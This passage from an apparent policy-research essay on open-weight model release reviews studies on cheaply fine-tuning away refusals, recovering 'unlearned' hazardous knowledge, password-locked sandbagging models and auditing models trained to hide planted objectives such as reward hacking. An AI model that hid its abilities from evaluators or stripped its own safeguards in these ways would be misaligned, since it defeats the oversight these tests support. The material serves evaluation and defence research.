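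To test how much the ranking depends on the chosen values, Commey varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the bounds Commey chose for the inputs. With narrower bounds, controlled access comes first in only 7.7% of combinations. With wider ones it comes first in 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for open weights with safeguards. Even the middle bounds are tilted toward faster adversaries on the central question, because they let the adversaries' rate range from 0.3 to 3 times the defenders' rate, and adversaries are faster in about three quarters of that range.

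Opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wider access both affect the result more than the speed of substitution does. Controlled access wins at 25.3% of the points in the quarter of the range where adversaries substitute most slowly, and at 12.9% in the quarter where they substitute fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. Raising the benefits of wider access cuts that share from 31.5% to 6.5%. The overall winner is therefore of limited use to a reader who cares only about security, because it depends partly on benefits such as lower prices and privacy.

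In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that faster substitution by adversaries always strengthens the case for release. Open release may become better than control once substitution is fast enough, but if opportunistic misuse is severe enough or the permanent loss large enough, control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes. When a state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights doesn't deprive it of anything, so the only remaining reasons to withhold them are to prevent misuse by others and permanent losses.

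### Estimating the rates from the gap between open and closed models

The closest thing to a measurement of substitution is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, its analysts took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, so an open model could count as caught up with a slightly lower score. When they required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

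Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, which their developers may have worked harder to pass, and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. The LessWrong essay *how far behind are open models* compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data are imperfect, and private testers often use third-party hosts, which may make open models look worse than they are.

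Other estimates vary with the ability measured and the date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that by December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

The lag in cyberattack skills is the most directly relevant to security. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven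 months earlier. The second comparison rests on fewer tests, and nobody was defending the simulated networks.

AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Two later measurements suggest that open models did not repeat them right away. In preliminary tests, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest cyber-capable models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that lag for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index.

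All of these lags are shorter than the baseline waits of about 13 and 17 months in Commey's model, so his rates may be too low. The differences between the estimates also have a large effect on the model's result. If the average wait for a substitute were 93 days, a release would leave an actor only 0.02q better off after one year, compared with 0.26q if the average wait were nine months.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that tighter controls on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation could stretch the lag of Chinese models to nine months. Commey's formula assumes a constant rate, so that someone who has searched for two years is no more likely to succeed next month than someone who started yesterday. But falling training costs should raise the rate over time, while export controls or a joint decision by developers to withhold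 weights can lower it.

The larger difficulty is that the lag can't be used to tell which side is slower. An open-weight model reaches attackers and defenders on the same day, so the lag helps estimate only the part of the rate that all groups share. The central result depends on the difference between the groups, which comes from theft, private development, purchased access and other routes that leave little public record. Commey says the published evidence doesn't determine either rate.

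### From having the weights to using them

People who download a model also need the hardware to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, more than a small hospital or most petty criminals could run themselves. Assuming that opportunists immediately gain nearly all of q is therefore an overestimate for the largest models, at least until smaller versions appear or running costs fall. The assumption may be close to the truth for smaller or cheaper models. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack would cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

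After finding a suspected software flaw, defenders must confirm it, write a fix and ship it before anyone is safer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that language models have made suspected flaws easy to find, so the scarce resource is now the people who do the rest. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview had helped to find many of them. Mozilla has staff and automated tools for confirming and fixing flaws. A volunteer maintainer who receives as many reports may fall behind, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

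Commey tested this by adding a delay between release and effective use. Defenders and sophisticated adversaries received the weights at the same time, and immediate release with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than the adversaries did. Nobody has measured those delays, how many attackers a public release newly enables, or how often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, as some did after the break-in at Hugging Face.

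The mathematical model doesn't include safety researchers as a separate group, and they would need their own rates. Its defenders gain by running the released AI model, and a hosted service is often an adequate substitute for that. For research that needs white-box access, the most likely substitute is an older open-weight model, so a new release adds little unless the behaviour under study appears only in the newest models.

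## Experiments with fine-tuning

How much a release helps attackers or researchers also depends on how they can modify the weights. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars. It can also let evaluators see what a model can do when it isn't refusing or holding back. Some experiments have measured both effects at once.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights using the same gradient calculation as the original training. The starting weights already hold grammar, facts and some ability to reason, so the trainer only has to change how the model uses them. A few dozen examples can be enough, whereas the original training takes trillions of fragments of text.

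Adjusting every weight in a large model is still expensive, largely because of memory. For each weight that it adjusts, the computer must also store a gradient and usually a running average of earlier gradients. A low-rank update avoids most of this cost. The trainer freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to add to them. If W is a grid of weights, the new grid is

W′ = W + BA

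where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a million weights in all. If B has 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and A has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, the trainer adjusts only 8,000 numbers, or 0.8% of a million. Multiplying B by A spreads those numbers over the whole grid, so every weight can still change. The limitation is that each of the correction's 1,000 rows has to be a mixture of the same four rows of A. A change of manner, such as answering where the model used to refuse, seems to fit within that limit.

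Low-rank updates, which adjust fewer numbers than full fine-tuning, can weaken a model's safeguards more. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), a study of models that read images as well as text, compared the two methods on the same data, which included some unsafe examples. The models given low-rank updates were less safe but about equally helpful, probably because models trained this way learn more from a small number of examples, including unsafe ones. When the researchers removed the unsafe examples, the two methods gave similar results.

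### Why the knowledge survives

Safety training can teach a model to decline certain requests without removing the information it would need to answer them. The training rewards the model for declining, which it can do by changing how it replies, and does not penalise it for retaining the information.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) measured models' knowledge and willingness to help separately. The researchers tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, which are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous expertise. They looked at the probability the model gave to each of the four answers, so that a refusal couldn't hide its knowledge. To measure willingness, they counted how often the model complied with openly dangerous requests.

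On the biology questions, the Llama 3 models scored from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing their safeguards hardly changed the scores. It did raise compliance with dangerous requests, from less than 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95% for the modified ones.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying the share of questions it answers correctly by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises when someone removes the safeguards. For example, a large model that answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 4% of dangerous requests has a product of 0.80 × 0.04, or about 0.03. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90%, the product becomes 0.72, a gap of 0.69. For a small model that answers 55% correctly, the same change in compliance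 raises the product from 0.022 to 0.495, a gap of about 0.47.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards makes larger models more dangerous than smaller ones because they know more, though models of different sizes look almost equally safe with safeguards in place. This held in both families they tested, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, at sizes from half a billion to 405 billion weights. A developer who tests only the release version, with its safeguards in place, will therefore miss how the risk grows with model size. As of mid-2025, they had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open models with the safeguards removed.

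The product is a rough measure. Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so even a model without the relevant knowledge gets some credit for it. A model may also be worse at answering dangerous open-ended questions than at picking the right option in harmless ones, in which case the product overstates the danger. Neither problem affects the main finding that compliance rose while knowledge did not change.

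### The price of removing refusal

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports the result that people still cite most often on cost. The fine-tuning cost less than $200 and used a single graphics processor. Meta had invested heavily in the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, but after a low-rank update the 70-billion-weight version refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and kept its scores on two tests of general ability.

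That price has since fallen. A year later, *Badllama 3* (2024) reported doing the same to the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50, and to the 8-billion-weight version for under 50 cents. It estimated that the computing time needed fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. As late as September 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* still based its argument on a cost of "a few hundred dollars", which makes removal look much more expensive than it is.

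These prices cover computing but not the skill and time of whoever runs it. However, according to *Badllama 3*, the finished modification fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copies of the model, so one skilled person can do the work for attackers who lack the skill. Cost is therefore almost no protection when a model's only safeguard is trained refusal, and the quality of the modified model matters more.

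### Whether the modified model is as good as the original

Press reports on 27 August 2026 said that existing open-weight models can be made to comply with harmful requests without losing ability. The reports were based on *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. For each pairing of model and attack, it tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result. It scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the reply was. All 21 models, including five that other researchers had hardened against such attacks, could be pushed above 0.74, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

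Hossain and colleagues allowed modified models to lose some ability. They accepted a model if its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen by no more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 50% could drop to 45%. Setting some limit was reasonable, because when they let the attack maximise harmfulness regardless of the damage, one model with 8 billion weights fell from 59% to 18% on the same test. A model that damaged is unlikely to be much help, even though it will agree to anything.

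The size of the loss also depends on what the researchers measure. Dombrowski and colleagues found no loss of knowledge in multiple-choice scores after fine-tuning, but when the same models wrote answers to harmless trivia questions and another model graded them, quality had dropped by 10 to 30 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues defend using a single test by pointing out that when its score falls by 10% or more, scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fall by as much. That shows that their test catches most general damage, but the other scores could still fall when the test score doesn't.

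The loss of quality from fine-tuning gives defenders little protection. The loss was smaller in larger models, and a different technique, which edits the weights without any training, caused almost none.

Nearly all the models in the August reports were small, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Hossain and colleagues ran only preliminary checks on larger ones. Those checks give no sign that size protects a model. Under one form of fine-tuning, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. Dombrowski and colleagues had already raised compliance in a model with 405 billion weights.

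A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may also weaken the model's refusal safeguards without noticing. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 0.35 on average after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. The accidental damage is much smaller, but it affects honest users, who then offer the weakened model to their own customers.

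### Removing refusal is easier than adding ability

In all of these experiments, the attacker recovered abilities that the developer had trained into the model. Teaching a model something new is a separate problem, and OpenAI studied both problems before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an adversary with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

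Further training needed only a little adjustment to bring the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its score on a hard science test. Wallace and colleagues then used OpenAI's most effective internal methods to train the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the modified model no longer refused to answer. On a set of written questions about making biological weapons, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, and the modified one beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite training aimed at that weakness. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model, to be below its threshold for high biological risk. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one internal test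 and lower on the others. On four outside tests it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access.

The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. Its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it stayed behind o3. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model had never refused these tasks, so refusals had not been lowering its scores. They add that most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which OpenAI had already tried hard to correct in earlier training. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching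 a program's code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system the failures would attract attention.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result, since the tests helped it decide to release the model. However, it fine-tuned only its own model for misuse and compared it with unmodified rivals, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous next to them than it was. Wallace and colleagues admit that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability for misuse, because they had little training data and used basic software to run the model.

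Their comparison covers open models up to mid-2025, and later ones are much stronger. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models lag closed ones by well under a year on cyber tasks. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so the best open models of mid-2026 have very probably overtaken it without any malicious training. The estimate doesn't cover how much malicious training would add to the newer models. A model trained less thoroughly than gpt-oss might gain more from it.

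If the gpt-oss results carry over to other models, the danger of a release depends mainly on what the developer has already taught the model. An attacker can unlock those capabilities for a few dollars, but may spend millions to improve on them modestly. Each more capable open model would therefore make attackers more capable, even if their methods never improved. Wallace and colleagues expected that, at the current pace of progress, even small open models might one day cross OpenAI's threshold for high risk.

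### Building models with known flaws

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to make it worse in a controlled way, which attackers seldom aim to do. This is how they plant the flaws for auditing games. They call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

Evaluators worry about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do during a test. Developers and governments use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how strictly to guard a model, so one that did badly on purpose would end up with too few safeguards. A model organism of sandbagging keeps the ability but shows it only when given a secret password. Anyone with the password can therefore prove that the model is underperforming and hasn't lost the skill.

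In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on at least one task, and the other three were harmless but could have odd habits that might arouse suspicion. The second team had to work out which was which, and had a weaker model that they knew to be honest for comparison.

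The investigators first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, without being allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. One of those three was functionally identical to the honest model they already had. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct answers.

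The investigators then had up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. They trained a model on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, and measured how much its score improved. This restored full performance in the underperformer they had missed. Its scores rose sharply on task after task, and they identified it with confidence. Their total rose only to two out of five, partly because they never got round to testing every model on every task. Analysis after the contest showed that one demonstration would also have restored the other underperformer to full performance, raising its score by 35 percentage points on the only task where it was holding back.

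These results are compatible because fine-tuning can undo concealment without showing whether there was any. Training on a demonstration sometimes improved the harmless models too, because they learned from it, so a higher score afterwards is weak evidence that a model was hiding anything. But an evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is may not have to decide whether it was hiding. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune on the task itself to remove any possible sandbagging, and treat reliable detection as an unsolved problem.

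The method requires a correct solution to the kind of task in question. Training the models to stop refusing did not improve the underperforming models' results. Demonstrations from other tasks helped with the model that held back on nearly everything, but they can't be relied on for a model that holds back on a single task. Evaluators testing whether a model can do something that no person or model has yet done may have no solution to show it.

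The contest was also small. Both underperformers were built from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the tasks had clear right answers. A flaw that researchers plant with a password may be easier to undo than one that arises by itself. A model that had come to conceal its abilities on its own might resist the training, or might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

### Suppressed knowledge and what its return measures

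*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest example of an experiment that serves both safety researchers and attackers. It tests unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model rather than just train the model to refuse. Using eight unlearning methods, the researchers assembled 65 versions of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) that were supposed to no longer contain knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to restore that knowledge with eleven attacks, five that used only input text and six that changed the model's weights or activations.

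On their summary measure, the most successful method was representation rerouting, which disrupts the activations that accompany hazardous material. Before unlearning, the model answered 0.70 of the biology questions correctly. Afterwards it managed 0.26, when guessing among four answers would give 0.25. To check that a method hadn't simply ruined the model, Che and colleagues gave each one an unlearning score:

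score = (drop in biology − drop in general ability) / (original biology score − score from guessing)

Representation rerouting lowered the biology score by 0.44, while general ability, a weighted average of three other tests, fell by only 0.01. This gives an unlearning score of (0.44 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.25), or 0.96, where 1 would mean that the model had lost the biology knowledge and kept all its other abilities.

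The best attack through text raised the biology result only from 0.26 to 0.28, so an evaluator with black-box access would have had good reason to believe that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. This restored 0.40 of the 0.44 lost to unlearning, or 91%, which shows that the knowledge was still in the weights, in a form that questions couldn't elicit.

Within 16 steps, each being one adjustment of the weights, fine-tuning restored more than 30 percentage points of the lost performance for every unlearning method that had left the model usable. For six of the eight methods, a single step restored more than 25 points. The only method that resisted fine-tuning reasonably well had damaged the model's fluency so badly that the model was of little use to an attacker.

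An attacker can use these figures to decide which safeguards are worth attacking. An evaluator can use them to address the weakness of black-box testing, which can't rule out failures that an untried prompt would reveal. Engineers deal with a similar uncertainty by testing a structure under a heavier load than they expect it to bear in use. Che and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning could serve as a similar stress test for models. They treated the text attacks as stand-ins for attacks nobody had thought of yet, and compared their success with that of fine-tuning.

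On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed an attack that it kept secret from the other participants, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65. If an evaluator fine-tunes a model and still can't recover the knowledge, that is fairly good evidence that new prompts won't recover it either, at least for models like these. The five exceptions make this a cautious estimate, not a guarantee, and all 65 models descend from the same small model.

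The estimate's usefulness depends on who will hold the weights. If the developer publishes them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and 0.66 measures the risk directly. If the developer keeps them private, attackers are limited to text, and the true figure for representation rerouting may be much nearer to 0.28. A closed developer who acted on 0.66 might therefore withhold a model that was safe enough to serve. Milder forms of tampering could help such developers estimate the risk, because their success correlated with that of the text attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model improved its predictions of the worst text attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

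### Who gains more from fine-tuning

Attackers and evaluators both look for the worst a model can do, but an attacker can stop at the first modified copy that works, while an evaluator who finds nothing has to decide whether they missed something. Suppose each attempt to break a safeguard has an independent 7% chance of success. In about one case in eighteen, all of an evaluator's forty attempts will fail, and the evaluator will report that the safeguard held. An attacker who then makes forty fresh attempts on the same model has about a 95% chance of breaking it. The evaluator also has to avoid false alarms, which ruined the investigators' score in the sandbagging contest but only waste an attacker's time.

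The attacker's advantage is smaller when he wants to carry out a crime and not just get an answer. A novice who wants help with a pathogen can't easily tell a correct instruction from a plausible mistake, so he also needs reliable answers, and a loss of 10 to 30 points in answer quality could matter a lot to him. It would matter much less to a fraudster who wants persuasive messages and can quickly judge them himself.

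Compared with what each side would have had without the release, attackers also gain more than safety researchers. A developer can run worst-case tests before publishing anything, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Outside researchers do depend on open weights, but Che and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues got their results from Llama models released in 2024. A newer and stronger model would have added little to those findings, whereas an attacker who removes its refusals gains all of its additional ability. Outsiders need the newest model's weights mainly to check how dangerous that model is once modified. Such checks are valuable, but they largely measure a risk that the release itself created.

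The other uses of fine-tuning help researchers more than attackers. Attackers have little reason to build models with planted flaws, and a method that reveals hidden abilities in an open model can help developers of closed models test theirs. Researchers could also do some of this work through providers' fine-tuning services, without the model's weights being published.

For a new and highly capable model, fine-tuning favours attackers because it gives them cheap and immediate access to whatever capabilities the developer trained into it. For an older or weaker model, it probably favours researchers. Removing that model's refusals exposes little that attackers couldn't get elsewhere, and the model is still good enough for most of the experiments from which evaluators have learned how to test stronger models.

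## Experiments with reading and changing a model's internal activity

Fine-tuning can restore an ability that a model was hiding, but it works best when the evaluator already suspects which ability to test. An auditor who doesn't know what, if anything, is wrong with a model would rather look inside it. Researchers who have the weights can search the model's activations for an aim or bias that its answers don't reveal, or change the activations and see how the answers change.

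### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a large model produces thousands of activations for every fragment of text. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers look for patterns across many activations.

A linear probe tests for a pattern that the researcher has chosen in advance. It converts a list of activations, h, into a probability that some description applies, for example that a reply is deceptive:

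p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h means multiplying each activation by the matching number in a list w and adding the results. The researcher fits w and the constant b to examples with known answers, such as truthful and deceptive replies. Suppose there are only two activations, h = (3, 1), and the fitted values are w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A probe may respond to features unrelated to deception. In the sandbagging contest, Taylor and colleagues found that probes correctly pointed to one underperforming model but also raised false alarms over planted habits such as double negatives.

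A steering vector is a difference between two averages. The researcher records activations for two contrasting sets of texts, A and B, and subtracts:

v = (average of h over A) − (average of h over B)

If the activations average (3, 2) for honest replies and (1, 1) for dishonest ones, the difference is v = (2, 1). Subtracting largely cancels out whatever the two sets share, such as topic and grammar. The researcher then adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model answers a new question. Adding half of v to (2, 2) gives (3, 2.5). If the answers change, the pattern influences the model's behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that the information is present.

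Both methods require the researcher to name a concept first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It learns a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rebuilds each list of activations from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The training penalises both errors in the rebuilt list and the total of the strengths f, so most strengths end up at zero. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0) for government, (0, 1) for technology and (0.6, 0.8) for AI regulation. The activations (3, 4) can be rebuilt from government at strength 3 and technology at strength 4, a total of 7, or from AI regulation alone at strength 5. The penalty therefore favours the single, more specific pattern. After training, a language model usually labels each pattern by reading the texts in which it is strong. Goodfire, a company, has published a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B.

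### AuditBench

In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared these methods with simpler ones on models with planted flaws. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters every user, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. The milder version of this training used only examples of evasive answers, and the stronger version also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

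The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model working as an agent that could choose its own questions and tools. After a fixed amount of work, it had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because in a real audit someone would have to check up to nine false leads.

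With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other tools use unusual text formats. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no conversation around it. Giving the investigator these tools one prompt at a time made no difference, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. The success rate rose when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results.

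| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% | Ordinary messages |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% | Ordinary messages |
| Prefilling in batches | 51.6% | Control over how the reply begins |
| User sampling in batches | 53.2% | Control over whose turn the model writes |
| Text completion in batches | 58.0% | Raw text without a chat format |
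| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Ability to change activations |

The white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about the first model's activations. The logit lens shows the words that a middle layer would predict if it were the last.

White-box tools helped on only a quarter of the models, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. On these models, the average success rate was 46.9% with a white-box tool, 40.2% with ordinary chat, and 86.6% with batched text completion. The tools made almost no difference on the models trained on conversations and given the milder training, and they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points on the half of the models given the stronger training.

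That last figure probably overstates how well text completion works, since a model that has read thousands of documents about its own flaw is likely to produce something similar when it continues raw text. There would be no such documents for a flaw that arose by accident. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and received the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

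### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Some tools turned up good evidence without raising the success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the investigator never used it. It used prefilling cautiously, starting replies with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

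Some tools misled the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time pursuing those faults. When it read summaries of automated test conversations, it questioned the model roughly a third as often as it did without them, and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found.

Even relevant evidence didn't always lead the investigator to the right explanation. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder flagged patterns related to the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the truth, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

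In other cases the evidence was enough. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one version of that model, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With the sparse autoencoder, which flagged patterns about AI governance and criticism of government, the investigator asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. It was found in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with batched prefilling and text completion.

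A more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study appeared, might make better use of the tools. But it would also do better with ordinary chat, so the advantage of white-box tools would not necessarily grow. *Pando* (2026), another test of interpretability methods, objects that such benchmarks don't limit the number of questions an investigator may ask. Investigators can then get much of the hidden information through questioning, which makes it hard to isolate what the internal evidence adds.

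### Why the best black-box tools may still need the weights

Sheshadri and colleagues count prefilling, user sampling and text completion as black-box tools because they involve only text input and output. But all three require control over the text format. Anyone with the weights has that control, while the two largest American laboratories have been withdrawing it from customers of their hosted services.

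Anthropic describes prefilling in its documentation but notes that some of its models reject it. According to its *Migration guide*, requests that use prefilling return an error on Claude Fable 5.1, as they did on Fable 5. The change predates Fable 5. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an April notice from a software supplier, reports that Claude 4.6 and later models don't support prefilling through any service that hosts them.

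OpenAI used to sell raw text completion. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, it called that interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models for it. The last few models that accepted raw text were due to shut down on 28 September 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns, presumably because they had been shut down. User sampling depends on the markers that separate speakers' turns, which a chat service normally inserts itself.

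Providers have a security reason to restrict these formats, because a tool that makes a model disclose a hidden behaviour can also make it produce other output it would normally avoid. Outside auditors of these companies' newest models are largely limited to ordinary chat, which succeeded 35.5% of the time, while auditors of open-weight models can use the method that succeeded 58.0% of the time.

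The 22.5-point difference is the strongest evidence in AuditBench that open weights help auditors, and none of it comes from reading activations. It may overstate the value of controlling the format, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test batches of ordinary chat questions, which might have narrowed the gap. A provider could also offer selected auditors raw text completion without releasing the weights.

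### Planted flaws and natural ones

Human investigators have had more success with a sparse autoencoder than the automated investigator did. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. The model learned to exploit the reward model's errors and hide this. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams who investigated the model discovered its objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which patterns were active.

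Szablewski and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn much from such results about flaws that nobody planted. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. They tested this in small models of about a billion weights by planting three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method.

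Although the models behaved alike, the tools did much better on some than on others. Among conventional training methods, none was consistently the easiest or hardest to read, but quirks were often hardest to read when the researchers had mixed examples of them into the model's original training, which is closer to how an accidental flaw would arise. Quirks were generally harder still to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. A tool's score on a planted flaw may therefore depend as much on how someone planted it as on how good the tool is. The models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect could differ in larger ones.

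In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected thousands of odd behaviours that models showed in response to realistic prompts, rather than using planted flaws. They then edited the prompts to find out what caused the behaviours. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had caused the error.

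Each of these experiments tests whether a particular edit changes the behaviour, so it provides a question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if it changed it by 15 or less. They put these questions to a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which saw the conversation but couldn't run the edit. In some trials it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, or a model trained to describe activations in plain language.

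None of the tools improved the predictor's results overall. This held for two target models and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model spend a night optimising each tool's instructions and settings, but this didn't help. The tools improved some predictions but made about as many worse.

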